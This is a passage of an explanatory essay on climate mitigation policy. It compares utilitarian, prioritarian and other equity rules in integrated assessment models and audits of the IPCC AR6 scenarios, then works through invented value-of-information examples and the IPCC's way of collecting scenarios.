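The choice of ranking rule affects both how much the world cuts emissions and which regions make the cuts. *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models* (Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel, 2026) found that the prioritarian rule led to deeper cuts than the utilitarian one under every standard scenario for population and growth. It also put more of the burden on developed regions, while the utilitarian rule spread it more evenly.

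Biswas and colleagues then asked which uncertainties most affect how far emissions fall by 2050. Value judgements explained more than half of the variation. Uncertainty about population and economic growth came next, and mattered more towards the end of the century. The climate's response to emissions mattered least.

That result supports the idea that values can matter more than forecasts, but it partly reflects how much disagreement over values the researchers chose to include, because an input explains more of the variation when analysts vary it more widely. If changing the values moves the recommended cut by up to 20 points either way and changing the climate assumptions moves it by up to 10, values explain 80 percent of the variation. If the analysts consider only half that range of values, the share drops to 50 percent.

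How the burden is divided may be less sensitive to forecasts than the total is. *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget* (Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel, 2025) uses a model that first caps world emissions to keep warming below 2 °C, then divides the budget by a utilitarian or a prioritarian rule. Biswas and colleagues report that each region's share barely depends on which scenario for population and growth comes true. They call the cap limitarian, though it limits the world's emissions, not how much any individual may have.

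An early version of JUSTICE gives a reason for caution about linking a rule to a temperature. In *Exploring the impact of modelling assumptions on distributive justice using JUSTICE*, Biswas, Akoluk and colleagues ran three rules to 2300 with two climate modules, one from the older model RICE and the other FaIR, which better represents feedbacks between warming and the carbon cycle. They also tried separating the losses from the rest of welfare so that the model couldn't trade one against the other.

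| Version | Utilitarian | Prioritarian | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICE climate, losses included in welfare | Well below 2.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 12 °C |
| FaIR climate, losses included in welfare | 4 °C or more, the hottest | 4 °C or more | 4 °C or more |
| RICE climate, losses separate | The hottest | 2 °C or more | 2 °C or more, but below prioritarian |

The egalitarian rule gives by far the hottest world in the first row and the coolest in the third. Nobody has evidence about economic damage at 12 °C, so that figure mainly shows what the optimiser does when the equations allow that much warming. The claim that "an egalitarian policy means less warming" therefore depends on the particular model as well as on ethics.

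### Regions that learn by trial and error

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version of the model, which replaces the single planner with 12 regions. The regions learn by reinforcement learning, an AI method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. Each region chooses every year how much of its emissions to cut and how much income to save. The rewards are a cooler world and higher world output. Training with 100 different weightings of these two goals produced 22 policies, none of which beats another on both.

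The researchers compared three of the 22 policies with the result from RICE50+, a conventional model with one planner. Emissions were most equal across regions under the compromise policy. They were less equal under the policy that favoured the climate, possibly because developing regions had to hold their emissions down. They were also less equal under the policy that favoured output, probably because rich regions emitted more. In RICE50+, the Gini index of emissions rose to around 50 by 2100.

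These results do not test a rule of justice, because the model gives the regions none to follow. All 12 regions receive the same reward, so a region is not penalised separately when its own people do badly. Equal emissions are also a poor substitute for equal well-being when one region has sunshine and cheap batteries and another has coal and cold winters. Biswas and colleagues say that fair policy design would need separate equity goals. They also acknowledge that the policies may be unrealistic, since the model has the world begin cutting emissions in 2015. Even with that early start, warming under their compromise policy reaches about 3.5 °C by 2300.

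### Equal shares of what

People who agree on equality can still disagree about what to equalise. Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024) studied this with a model of a net-zero electricity system in 2050 for 28 European countries. They found the cheapest system, then allowed the cost to rise by 5, 10 or 15 percent and maximised or minimised the amount of one technology. Repeating this for four technologies, in each country and in Europe as a whole, gave 696 systems.

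Each system was scored on six principles. Three compare a country's generating capacity with its population, economic output or past emissions. The fourth compares the electricity a country generates with what it uses, and the fifth measures how much of its available land the equipment covers. The sixth, known as grandfathering, compares each country's capacity in the system with the capacity it already has.

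A country's position can change completely depending on the principle used. Luxembourg imports about 80 percent of its electricity and has little capacity for its population or wealth, but that capacity covers a large share of its available land. Norway has a lot of capacity for its population and wealth, but it covers only a small share of the available land.

Which system is most equal also depends on the principle. By self-sufficiency, it is the one with as much solar power as possible in Germany, at 10 percent above the lowest cost. By ability to pay, it is the one with as much onshore wind as possible in Germany, at 5 percent above the lowest cost. The lowest Gini index that any system achieved ranged from 6.4 to 38.6 across the principles, but this range doesn't show that some principles are harder on Europe than others, because the indices measure different things, such as land use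 and capacity per person.

All six principles are egalitarian in the sense of the five rules, because Vågerö and colleagues used the Gini index for each. The study uses capacity as a stand-in for both benefits and burdens, since turbines bring jobs and spoil views. This hardly matters for a Gini index, but a prioritarian, who favours the worse-off, would have to know whether a wind farm is a benefit or a burden to tell which countries those are.

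The cheapest system was less equal than the real system of 2022 under all five principles that allow the comparison. None of the 696 sampled systems was more equal than the real one when judged by either ability to pay or past emissions. The researchers sampled only extreme designs, some of them impractical, so more equal systems may exist within the same budget.

### Two audits of the AR6 scenarios

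Two groups have checked what the scenarios in the IPCC's AR6 database imply for different regions, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Scheifinger and colleagues tested 574 scenarios against the five rules and found that most fit at least one, most often the prioritarian rule. In *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024) found that today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue to 2050 in all 556 scenarios they examined. In a conference poster, *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios*, Jayaraman and Kanitkar call equity "completely absent".

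Scheifinger and colleagues looked at how energy use in buildings, energy use in transport, and meat consumption change between 2020 and 2050 in up to ten world regions.

| Rule | What a scenario must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Raise total consumption per person by at least 5% |
| Prioritarian | Raise a total that gives extra weight to regions with less |
| Egalitarian | Bring the Gini index down to a target, such as 25 for transport energy |
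| Sufficientarian | Bring every region up to a minimum, such as 90 kilocalories of meat per person a day |
| Limitarian | Keep every region under a maximum, such as 210 kilocalories of meat |

If energy use per person rises from 10 to 15 in a poor region and falls from 100 to 90 in a rich region of the same size, the sum of logarithms rises and the scenario passes the prioritarian test, which measures the direction of change. The rich region still uses six times as much energy as the poor one in 2050, so Kanitkar and colleagues, who measure the remaining gap, would rightly report a large inequality. The two audits agree where they overlap, since Scheifinger and colleagues found no scenario in which regional energy use or meat consumption fully converges by 2050.

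They also measured different things. Scheifinger and colleagues didn't test income, and they included scenarios with up to 2.5 °C of peak warming, whereas Kanitkar and colleagues included only 1.5 °C and 2 °C scenarios. The second audit also found that developed countries use more fossil fuel per person in 2050 than developing countries and remove less carbon dioxide, which a test based only on consumption would miss.

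The prioritarian test is easy to pass because it compares 2050 with 2020, whereas a prioritarian choosing a pathway would compare the available pathways with each other. If the three groups in the earlier example have 9, 30 and 60 today, then P, Q and R all pass, so the test doesn't help in choosing among them. The egalitarian test is probably also easier to pass than it looks. Its energy targets come from a scenario that counts inequality within countries, but the test uses regional averages, which hide that inequality.

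The limitarian result is more informative. Fewer scenarios fit this rule than any other, and none of the 305 scenarios with data on meat kept every region under the maximum, although the researchers set it above the World Health Organization's recommended range. The modellers have barely explored futures in which rich regions consume much less. The scenarios that come closest to this cut total energy demand, while those that rely on carbon removal are the most consistent in bringing every region up to the minimum for energy. A government's choice of rule could therefore affect which technologies it wants to fund.

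Both groups trace the pattern to assumptions that modellers make before running their models. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, point to inequalities built into the models and the scenario frameworks. Scheifinger and colleagues point to SSP2, the storyline behind most of the database, which assumes that poorer regions grow and income gaps narrow moderately. Most of the scenarios that passed came from studies that were not about justice. The prioritarian result largely reflects SSP2 and provides little information about climate policy.

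Some inequality might still be justified. In *Large inequalities in climate mitigation scenarios*, Millward-Hopkins, Saheb and Hickel (2024) examine six theories of justice and the defences of inequality based on them, such as the claim that people deserve what they earn through talent and hard work if everyone had a fair chance. They argue that the case against these defences is much stronger for inequality between countries than within them. This is convincing for the claim about talent and hard work, because a child born in Chad did not have the same chances as one born in Switzerland.

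Modellers can design scenarios in which incomes are more equal. The Global Justice Project's *The Global Justice Report* describes one in which the highest incomes are five times the lowest and warming reaches 1.8 °C. It contrasts this with a scenario of persistent inequality and slow decarbonisation, labelled "current policies", in which warming exceeds 4 °C. The two scenarios also differ in how fast they decarbonise, so the comparison can't show that equality lowers the temperature. The 4 °C figure is also far above the 2.7 to 2.8 °C that Climate Action Tracker and UNEP project for current policies.

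### Leaving inequality to the tax system

Many economists would object to ranking pathways by any of these rules except the largest total income. They argue that climate policy is an inefficient way to help the poor, and that a government that wants less inequality should choose the pathway with the most income and then redistribute it.

The three-pathway example shows how strong this argument can be. If the government chooses P and transfers 8 from the rich group to the poor one, the groups have 18, 40 and 72. Every group is then better off than it would be on either Q or R. No rule that ranks outcomes only by how well off people are could place Q or R above this one, unless the rule has a ceiling.

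The usual reply is that the transfers often don't happen. Vågerö and colleagues point out that recommending the lowest-cost pathway means assuming either that the inequality is unimportant or that efficient redistribution will correct it. The second assumption may be reasonable within a country that has a working benefits system, but it is much weaker between countries, because no world government can tax people in Germany to pay people in Bangladesh.

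The government can calculate how likely the transfer must be for P to be the better choice. Measured by the sum of logarithms, P scores 10.86 with the transfer and 10.37 without it, while Q scores 10.53. P is therefore better only if the transfer has more than about a 31 percent chance of happening. Even if the transfer happens, losing half the money to administration and fraud would leave the poor group with 14, the same as on Q.

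The objector can fairly reply that Q costs the rich group 10 compared with P, which is more than the transfer of 8. If rich voters would block the transfer, it is not obvious why they would accept Q. One possible reason is that a pathway that has closed coal plants or built railways is harder to reverse than a payment, which a parliament can cancel in any budget. Another is that people notice a tax more than slower income growth, though a government that relies on this is not being very open with its voters.

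Governments can avoid part of the dispute by ranking each pathway together with its transfer policy, instead of ranking the pathways alone. A minister can reasonably prefer P to Q if the law that enacts P also includes the transfer, but prefer Q if the government only promises to consider helping the poor later.

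## Testing whether a forecast or distributional information would change the choice

A government that has settled on its equity weights may still be unsure how much the rest of the world will emit and which of its own people will bear the losses on each pathway. If it can pay to study only one of these questions before choosing a pathway, it should compare how likely each study is to change its choice and how much better the new choice would be.

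### The argument and its premises

For some choices, there is an argument that the study should be about distribution:

1. Information is worth having for a choice only if some possible answer would change that choice.
2. For some choices, the same pathway is best at every plausible level of world emissions, but not under every plausible division of the harm.
3. For those choices, learning how the harm is divided is therefore worth more than a better emissions forecast.

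The conclusion follows because the premises make the forecast worth nothing and the distributional information worth something. The first premise is nearly a definition, as long as the information serves only one choice. One example is enough to make the second premise true, but it doesn't show how common such choices are. The second premise also depends on what counts as plausible. Almost any ranking reverses if analysts allow extreme enough emissions, so a ministry could rig the test by setting one range wide and the other narrow.

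### Whether climate science is the right knowledge

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, makes a broader version of the argument in *Technologies of Humility* (2003). She groups climate modelling with risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis as predictive methods that share three weaknesses. They give more weight to known risks than unknown ones, exclude people who cannot put their case in the experts' terms, and are poorly suited to handling challenges to their starting assumptions. Toxicologists, for example, kept refining their tests of single chemicals, although people encounter many chemicals at once. Jasanoff wanted to complement prediction, not replace it, by asking what any project is for, who will be hurt, who benefits and how we can know.

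In *Knowledge for a just climate*, Jasanoff (2021) asks whether climate science is the right science, meaning knowledge that shows what to do about the most unequal harms. Researchers often ask how to make the science more usable, but the hundreds of thousands of people who have marched for climate action already find it usable enough. Jasanoff suggests that social research on vulnerability might do more for fair policy than further refinements in natural science.

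One of her examples concerns what scientists count. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in India, proposed separating the "luxury emissions" of the rich from the "subsistence emissions" of the poor. Suppose two countries each emit 100 million tonnes. Growing and cooking food accounts for 80 million tonnes in the first country and 10 million in the second. If each must cut 30 million tonnes, the second can leave its food emissions alone, but the first must cut at least 10 million tonnes from food. Even a perfect forecast of total emissions would not show this difference.

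Jasanoff's question goes further than the three-step argument, which takes the options and the measure of loss as given. Her claim is also harder to test. She supports it with cases in which people ignored or resisted climate science. These cases show that someone has to choose what to measure before anyone can calculate the value of measuring it, but they don't show that different science would have led to fairer policy.

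### A choice that depends on who bears the loss

Analysts calculate the value of perfect information by comparing a choice made now with a choice made after learning the answer:

value of learning x = min over c of E[loss(c)] − E[min over c of E[loss(c) given x]]

Here c is the option, x is the unknown, or several unknowns taken together, and E is an average over whatever remains uncertain. In the first term, the government picks one option for all values of x. In the second, it learns x and picks the best option for that value before the average is taken. If x covers everything uncertain, the result is the expected regret of choosing without the information. The value is never negative, because a government can ignore what it learns, and it is zero if the same option is best for every value of x.

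Suppose a country is choosing between pathway A, which relies on biofuel crops, and pathway B, which relies on nuclear power. (All the figures are invented.) Under A, the country would lose $6 billion if world emissions are low and $8 billion if they are high. Under B, it would lose $7 billion if emissions are low and $10 billion if they are high. Low and high emissions are equally likely. The poor would bear half of the loss under B. Under A, they would bear 20 percent of the loss if the crops grow on large estates and 80 percent if the crops displace small farms, and these two outcomes are also equally likely.

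The government counts each dollar lost by the poor five times. If the poor bear a share s of a loss L, the weighted loss is 5sL + (1 − s)L, or L × (1 + 4s).

| Poor's share of A's loss | World emissions | Weighted loss on A | Weighted loss on B | Better pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Low | 10.8 | 21 | A |
| 20% | High | 14.4 | 30 | A |
| 80% | Low | 25.2 | 21 | B |
| 80% | High | 33.6 | 30 | B |

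The expected weighted loss is 21 for A and 25.5 for B, so without a study the government chooses A. Knowing whether emissions will be low or high would not change this choice, because A has the smaller loss in both cases (18 against 21 if emissions are low, and 24 against 30 if they are high). The emissions forecast is therefore worth 0.

Learning the poor's share could change the choice. If the share is 20 percent, A's expected loss is 12.6 and the government keeps A. If it is 80 percent, A's expected loss is 29.4 and the government switches to B, which loses 25.5. The study therefore lowers the expected loss from 21 to 19.05, the average of 12.6 and 25.5, so it is worth 1.95. Learning both facts is also worth 1.95.

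The government needs to know only whether the poor would bear more or less than about 66 percent of A's loss. That threshold is 63 percent if emissions are low and 69 percent if they are high, so a forecast would help only if the share were between those two figures.

### A choice that depends on emissions

Now suppose the same country is choosing whether to leave an old sea wall as it is (A) or strengthen it (B). A loses 6 if emissions are low and 11 if they are high, while B loses 7 and 8. The poor again bear either 20 or 80 percent of the loss, but this time their share is the same for both options.

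| Poor's share of either loss | World emissions | Weighted loss on A | Weighted loss on B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Low | 10.8 | 12.6 | A |
| 20% | High | 19.8 | 14.4 | B |
| 80% | Low | 25.2 | 29.4 | A |
| 80% | High | 46.2 | 33.6 | B |

The government chooses B, which has an expected weighted loss of 22.5, against 25.5 for A. If it could learn emissions first, it would choose A when they are low and lose 18, and choose B when they are high and lose 24. Its average loss would fall from 22.5 to 21, so the forecast is worth 1.5. Learning the poor's share is worth 0, because the share multiplies both losses by the same number and the government would still choose B.

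The share of the loss borne by the poor nevertheless affects the expected weighted loss much more than emissions do. On B, the expected weighted loss is 13.5 if the poor bear 20 percent and 31.5 if they bear 80 percent, but it varies only between 21 and 24 with emissions. An analyst who ranked the unknowns by their effect on the predicted loss would therefore commission the wrong study.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between three Swiss sites for nuclear waste. A geological factor may strongly affect the chance that erosion will expose the waste within a million years without changing which site is best. The paper also gives an illustrative example with three protection systems that cost €13, €15 and €17 million. The middle one has the lowest total of cost and expected damage. Learning the strength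 of the cheapest system would be worth the most, €459,000, because that system might turn out to be strong enough. The cost of a failure is highly uncertain, but learning it would be worth only about €2,000.

Straub and colleagues also separate what a study could reveal from what is random. Knowing the greatest load the system will face would be worth €1.88 million, about twice as much as knowing everything else, but nobody can find it out in advance. Emissions forecasts also depend partly on things no study can establish today, such as who will win the elections of the 2040s.

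### Combined and unreliable studies

Two answers can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If B in the biofuel example instead lost 10 whatever happened to emissions, a weighted loss of 30, learning only emissions or only the poor's share would not change the choice of A. But if the government learned both that emissions will be high and that the poor's share is 80 percent, it would switch to B and save 3.6. There is a one-in-four chance of this, so the two answers are worth 0.9 together and nothing separately. Analysts who follow the argument's second premise and check one unknown at a time would miss this value.

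Real studies are also sometimes wrong. *Value of Information* (2017) notes that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the expected gain from any new information. The table shows what happens in the two original examples when a study has only some chance of being right.

| Chance the study is right | Study of the poor's share (biofuel choice) | Emissions forecast (sea wall choice) |
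|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |

A study that is right three times out of four has no value here, because the government would make the same choice whatever the result. This is a serious problem for the argument, since estimates of who bears the harm are often less reliable than emissions forecasts. Even if distributional information is more valuable in principle, spending money on a forecast can still be the better choice.

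### Published estimates of what climate information is worth

Economists have applied the same reasoning to climate research for decades. Nordhaus and Popp (1996), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, estimated that resolving uncertainty sooner would be worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion per year gained. Better knowledge of the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions accounted for 75 percent of the total value.

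Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge got a far larger figure with the cost-benefit model PAGE. Hope estimated the value of halving the uncertainty about the transient climate response, which is the warming after 70 years in which CO2 concentrations rise by 1 percent a year. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015), this would be worth $10.3 trillion if governments could adjust emissions by 2020, or $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030. These totals measure something different from Nordhaus and Popp's estimate. The closer comparison is the $0.6 trillion lost through the ten-year delay, or about $60 billion a year, which is still at least 30 times their estimate.

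Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing*, estimate the value of better satellite instruments, whereas both estimates above assume that learning happens without any such investment. In their earlier work, the world moves to a lower emissions path once satellites show, with 95 percent confidence, that warming exceeds 0.2 °C per decade. Better instruments would establish this sooner, which would be worth $16.7 trillion at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, $9 trillion at 3 percent and $1.1 trillion at 5 percent. Measuring changes in how clouds reflect sunlight would be worth roughly twice as much. Cooke et al. (2015) add that finding a low rate of warming sooner would have value, because it could avoid expensive and unnecessary emissions cuts.

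The United States government spends about $2 billion a year on climate science, according to the NASA scientist Bruce Wielicki. Even the lowest of the three satellite figures would pay for about 500 years of that. But the estimate depends on governments acting on what they learn. Cooke and colleagues say that information has value only if someone uses it, and that they use their trigger to calculate value, not as a prediction. Human-induced warming is now about 0.27 °C per decade, above the trigger, yet current policies still lead to well over 2 °C. The satellites are therefore probably worth much less than the calculated value.

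In one of their results, better instruments have a negative value. If the trigger commits the world to the very steep cuts associated with the Stern Review, and the discount rate is 5 percent, better instruments make the outcome $1.2 trillion worse, because they start a policy sooner that costs more than it saves at that rate. The rule that information cannot hurt assumes that the decision-maker can choose the best response to it, but here the trigger fixes the response in advance.

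None of these figures includes the value of learning who bears the harm. In DICE, the model behind the satellite estimates, that value would be zero because the model treats the world as a single region.

### A fivefold range in the carbon cost

Some of the best evidence for investing in prediction comes from Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*. They replaced the climate module in DICE with a better one and ran the model with 1,001 settings, all consistent with the observed climate. For each setting, they calculated the best emissions path and the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of CO2.

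| Scenario | Discount rate | Social cost of carbon per tonne (5–95% range) | CO2 emissions in 2050 (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Optimal", about 3 °C | 3.1% | $26 ($15–44) | 45 (39 to 49) |
| Well below 2 °C | 1.4% | $439 ($237–934) | 15 (2 to 24) |
| 1.5 °C with overshoot | 0.6% | $1,759 ($821–4,434) | 2 (−14 to 12) |

In the 1.5 °C scenario, uncertainty about the climate alone changes the carbon cost by a factor of five. It also leaves open whether the world in 2050 should remove 14 Gt a year from the air or may still emit 12 Gt. (The paper's abstract gives the range as −12 to 14.) A government would want to know which before deciding how much carbon removal to build.

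In the same study, however, knowing the climate setting today would not change decisions about the next few years. In every run for 1.5 °C and 2 °C, the model at first cuts emissions as fast as the researchers allow, whatever the climate setting. The world would still need to know the setting in time for later decisions. This result depends partly on the limit on the speed of cuts, which rises by 15 percent of emissions every three years. With a looser limit, the runs might diverge sooner.

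The table also shows the effect of a value judgement, the choice of discount rate. Smith and colleagues created the three scenarios mainly by changing this rate, and the median carbon cost rises 68-fold from the first to the last. Two governments with different rates would therefore disagree about the carbon cost even if they knew the climate perfectly. Climate research is still just as useful to a government that has chosen its rate.

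These results concern how the climate responds to emissions, not how much people will emit. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) makes the same distinction. It treats equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, as an uncertain parameter, separate from scenario uncertainty about population and income. Smith and colleagues find a correlation of 0.74 between sensitivity and the carbon cost in the 1.5 °C scenario, but leave the contribution of socioeconomic uncertainty to future work.

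The distinction matters because the argument's second premise mentions only emissions. Someone could accept all three steps and still want to fund satellites, because even governments that choose their emissions together need to know how strongly the climate responds to them.

### Equity weights and the cost of methane

Errickson, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Equity is more important for the social cost of methane*, estimated the harm from a tonne of methane at $933 under the high emissions of RCP8.5 and $710, or 24 percent lower, under the low emissions of RCP2.6. Uncertainty about the climate gave a wider range of $471 to $1,570 around the RCP8.5 estimate. Switching from the economic model FUND to DICE raised the estimate by about 160 percent. William Collins, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that physics is no longer the main source of uncertainty in the social cost of methane.

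Equity weights had an even larger effect. With η = 1, the harm is $8,290 a tonne when American income is the reference and $134 when sub-Saharan African income is the reference. These figures differ only because of the reference income, so it is more informative to compare them with FUND's estimate of $658, which does not account for inequality between regions.

Suppose an American gas company could prevent a tonne of leaks for $2,000.

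| Method | Harm from a tonne of methane (5–95% range) | Is prevention worth $2,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting between regions | $658 ($296–1,100) | No, across the whole range |
| Equity weights, American reference income | $8,290 ($4,560–12,900) | Yes, across the whole range |

The answer depends on which row the regulator uses, and better climate science would not change it within either row. If prevention cost $700, the unweighted range would include values that support each answer, so a regulator who rejected equity weights would have good reason to pay for better climate science.

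This supports the view that fairness can matter more than prediction, but it is not quite evidence for the argument's conclusion. An equity weight is a value judgement that no study can discover. Errickson and colleagues show that adopting weights changes the estimate a great deal, but not that learning more about who suffers from methane would do so.

### When the government can compensate the poor

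Transfers can remove the need for the distributional study. In the biofuel example, suppose a law guarantees that the poor never bear more than half of the loss on any pathway. If their share of A's loss would otherwise be 80 percent, the law reduces A's expected weighted loss from 29.4 to 21, which is less than B's 25.5. The government then chooses A whatever the share would have been, so learning the share in advance is worth nothing.

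The government still has to find out whom to pay, but it can do that later by checking which farmers have lost their land, which is usually easier than predicting who will.

The value of the study then depends on how likely the government is to keep its promise of compensation. The study is worth 1.95 if compensation will certainly not arrive, and nothing once the chance of compensation exceeds about 46 percent. A chance that high is easier to reach within a country than between countries.

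### How the weight affects the result

The biofuel result also depends on giving the losses of the poor a weight of five. If the weight is below about 2.1, A is better even when the poor bear 80 percent of its loss, so the study is worth nothing. If the poor have a fifth of other people's income, a weight of 2.1 corresponds to an η of about 0.46. The British Treasury uses an η of 1.3, well above that, but an agency that uses no weights in effect uses a weight of 1, which is below the 2.1 threshold.

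*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) observes that discussions of climate policy often mention distribution only in words. Its example is a 2023 report in which a committee of the American National Academies called for a "fair, equitable, and just" transition without formally defining these terms or assessing what to do if equity conflicted with employment or health. Nobody could use such a report to test whether distributional information would change a choice, because the test requires knowing the weight the committee gives to distribution, meaning how much extra loss to others it would accept to spare the poor.

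Emissions forecasts have an advantage here. In the sea wall example, the forecast has some value at every weight, including 0.5 at a weight of 1, so ministers who disagree about fairness could all agree to buy it.

### The cost of each kind of information

A study is worth commissioning only if its value exceeds its cost. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) checks this by subtracting the cost from the value. In the biofuel example, a survey with an 80 percent chance of being right is worth 0.27, so it should cost no more than $270 million if people who are not poor pay for it. If the poor paid for it through their taxes, each dollar of cost would count five times as much, and the limit would fall to $54 million.

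Emissions projections cost a finance ministry almost nothing, because organisations such as Climate Action Tracker publish them. Distributional information usually has to come from the country itself, and the extra detail can change the results. *National social cost of carbon* extends the FUND model to 198 countries, with separate estimates for each sector, and finds higher costs for low- and middle-income countries than simpler methods do.

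*Designing Climate Change Modelling to Support Societal Decisions* (Stainforth, 2026) describes a history of ever more complex and detailed climate models, limited mainly by computing power. It argues that supporting decisions requires rethinking this approach, including how many runs researchers need and how varied the models should be. The value-of-information formula supports this argument, because finding out whether a choice would change requires several different answers, and one extremely detailed run gives only one.

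### Consent and accountability

The formula measures only the value of information to the decision-maker. In the sea wall example, learning the poor's share has no value to the government, because it will strengthen the wall whatever the share is. But a family in a poor district might use that information to decide whether to move, object to the plan or demand compensation.

Information can also be necessary for consent. Jasanoff describes SCoPEx, a Harvard project that planned to launch a test balloon in Sweden as a step towards studying aerosols that could cool the planet. Scientists and indigenous groups persuaded the Swedish Space Agency to cancel the flight. A study of the flight's physical effects might well have found that it would hurt nobody. But Jasanoff objects that the researchers had gone ahead without the assent of people the flight might affect, such as the local Sámi, and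 a better forecast would not have secured that assent.

Accountability is a similar case. Jasanoff treats it as a separate standard for judging research, alongside safety, effectiveness and economic efficiency. It can favour either distributional information or forecasts. Voters need figures on who lost money to judge whether a government kept a promise to protect the poor, and emissions projections to judge whether it is on course to meet its climate pledge, even in a year when no minister is choosing between pathways.

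People also care who produces the figures. An IPCC report wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, and Indian glaciologists disputed it. The Indian government later created its own network of climate experts. Valuing the network only by the choices it changed would leave out part of its purpose, which was to ensure that India did not have to rely on outsiders for knowledge of its own glaciers and monsoons.

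## Commissioning and reporting the information policymakers need

A government that wants its own figures on glaciers or poor households can pay researchers to produce them. But most governments rely on pathways that modellers have already published and the IPCC has assessed. The IPCC no longer chooses which scenarios modellers produce.

### From commissioning scenarios to collecting them

The IPCC commissioned the 40 scenarios in its 2000 special report, partly to cover a wide range of possible emissions. Nappo traces how the IPCC gave up commissioning scenarios. Critics complained that the models' assumptions were hard to inspect and favoured some policies over others. A 2005 workshop report noted the objection that the IPCC would have a conflict of interest if it both created and assessed scenarios, especially as many modellers also wrote IPCC reports. For its fourth assessment, in 2007,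 the IPCC invited researchers to submit scenarios but still supplied the baselines. From the fifth assessment, in 2014, it left the baselines to researchers too.

The IPCC now describes itself as neutral about the assumptions behind the scenarios. In practice, the modelling teams and their funders choose those assumptions. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* that most of the teams are in Europe, North America and Japan, and that funding can reinforce certain technological assumptions, such as large-scale carbon removal. Many of these researchers work with the models they are criticising.

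### Diplomats and planners

Nappo judges ways of collecting scenarios by their ownership, logic and purpose. Ownership is about who controls the scenarios and the questions they address, logic is about how assessors draw conclusions from the collection, and purpose is about which users get the information they need.

The IPCC's working group on physical science has strong ownership of the model runs it assesses, because CMIP sets the experiments and the type of run each model contributes. The working group on mitigation accepts any scenario that passes basic checks. Its assessors can look for features shared by pathways from many teams, such as the early peak in emissions, or compare a few selected pathways. Two of the selected pathways in AR6 came from the same model and met the 1.5 °C goal, but the one set in a more cooperative world cost much less. This comparison is useful evidence for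 cooperation, but it covers only total costs and doesn't show who would pay them.

This suits diplomats, who need to know whether a temperature goal is achievable and how fast emissions would have to fall. Nappo notes that such information was a key input to the Paris Agreement. A national planning ministry also has to prepare for futures in which other governments don't cooperate, but the AR6 database contains few such scenarios. Nuclear power, for example, needs a large upfront investment and strong international cooperation. A country that chose it because it was cheapest in a middle-of-the-road future could be stuck with it in a future of regional conflict.

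The ministry also has to work out what a global pathway would mean for its own regions and industries, and Nappo finds the links between these levels weak. AR6 assessed about 500 national scenarios, but separately from the global ones, and low-income countries often lacked the data or modelling teams to contribute. The assessors also did not use the national results to judge whether the global pathways were politically feasible.

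### Biofuel in Brazil

Nappo illustrates the problem with a 2022 study of Brazilian biofuel by Koberle and colleagues. Brazil already has sugarcane farms, mills and distilleries that provide jobs. The study found that global models gave too little weight to this industry and produced much the same energy mix for Brazil as for many other regions. Regional models included more detail about the industry, but tended to leave out savings that depend on what the rest of the world does.

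Invented costs, in dollars per tonne of CO2 avoided, show how each kind of model could mislead a minister.

| | Biofuel | Electric cars | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, which ignores the existing mills | 70 | 50 | Electric cars |
| National model, which ignores falling world battery prices | 45 | 65 | Biofuel |
| Both models combined | 45 | 50 | Biofuel |

The national model correctly shows biofuel as the cheaper option here, but puts its advantage at $20 a tonne instead of $5. Suppose the minister then learns that new plantations would displace small farmers, whose losses add $10 a tonne to the cost of biofuel. That makes electric cars cheaper, but a minister who had only the national model would still choose biofuel.

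Koberle and colleagues conclude that each kind of model needs the other. Nappo doubts that the IPCC can get work that combines the two by waiting for teams to submit whatever they have already done.

### Two proposed reforms

In 2023, Peters and colleagues, who have worked on past IPCC assessments, proposed a structured ensemble in which modellers would work in several comparison projects. Reviewers would approve each project's questions and methods before anyone submitted results. A central body similar to CMIP would oversee the projects, one of which could focus on equity. The central body could require teams to model each climate goal in several kinds of society, including divided and unequal ones.

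The risk is political because whoever runs the central body decides which questions deserve an answer, a power the IPCC backed away from after 2005. A government that disliked the results could blame the choice of questions. Peters and colleagues would also keep accepting individual studies, so the collection would still be uneven.

In *Scenarios in IPCC assessments*, Pirani, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2024) prefer what Nappo calls a living database. Researchers would see the scenarios as the collection grew, and would do much of the checking and standardising themselves. This would give IPCC authors more time for analysis. Machine-learning tools might also help them find gaps in the collection early enough to ask for more scenarios.

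However, finding a gap does not give anyone a reason to fill it, and an open database could weaken the evidence. If ten teams work without seeing one another's results and all find that coal use must nearly disappear, their agreement is evidence for that conclusion. The evidence is weaker if the tenth team has seen the other nine results, because it may have quietly revised an odd result before submitting.

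Nappo does not choose between the reforms. For a national planner, the structured ensemble looks more promising, because most of the missing scenarios are ones that no team has had much reason to run. The ensemble would be easier to defend if the central body published its reasons for choosing each question.

### What users ask for

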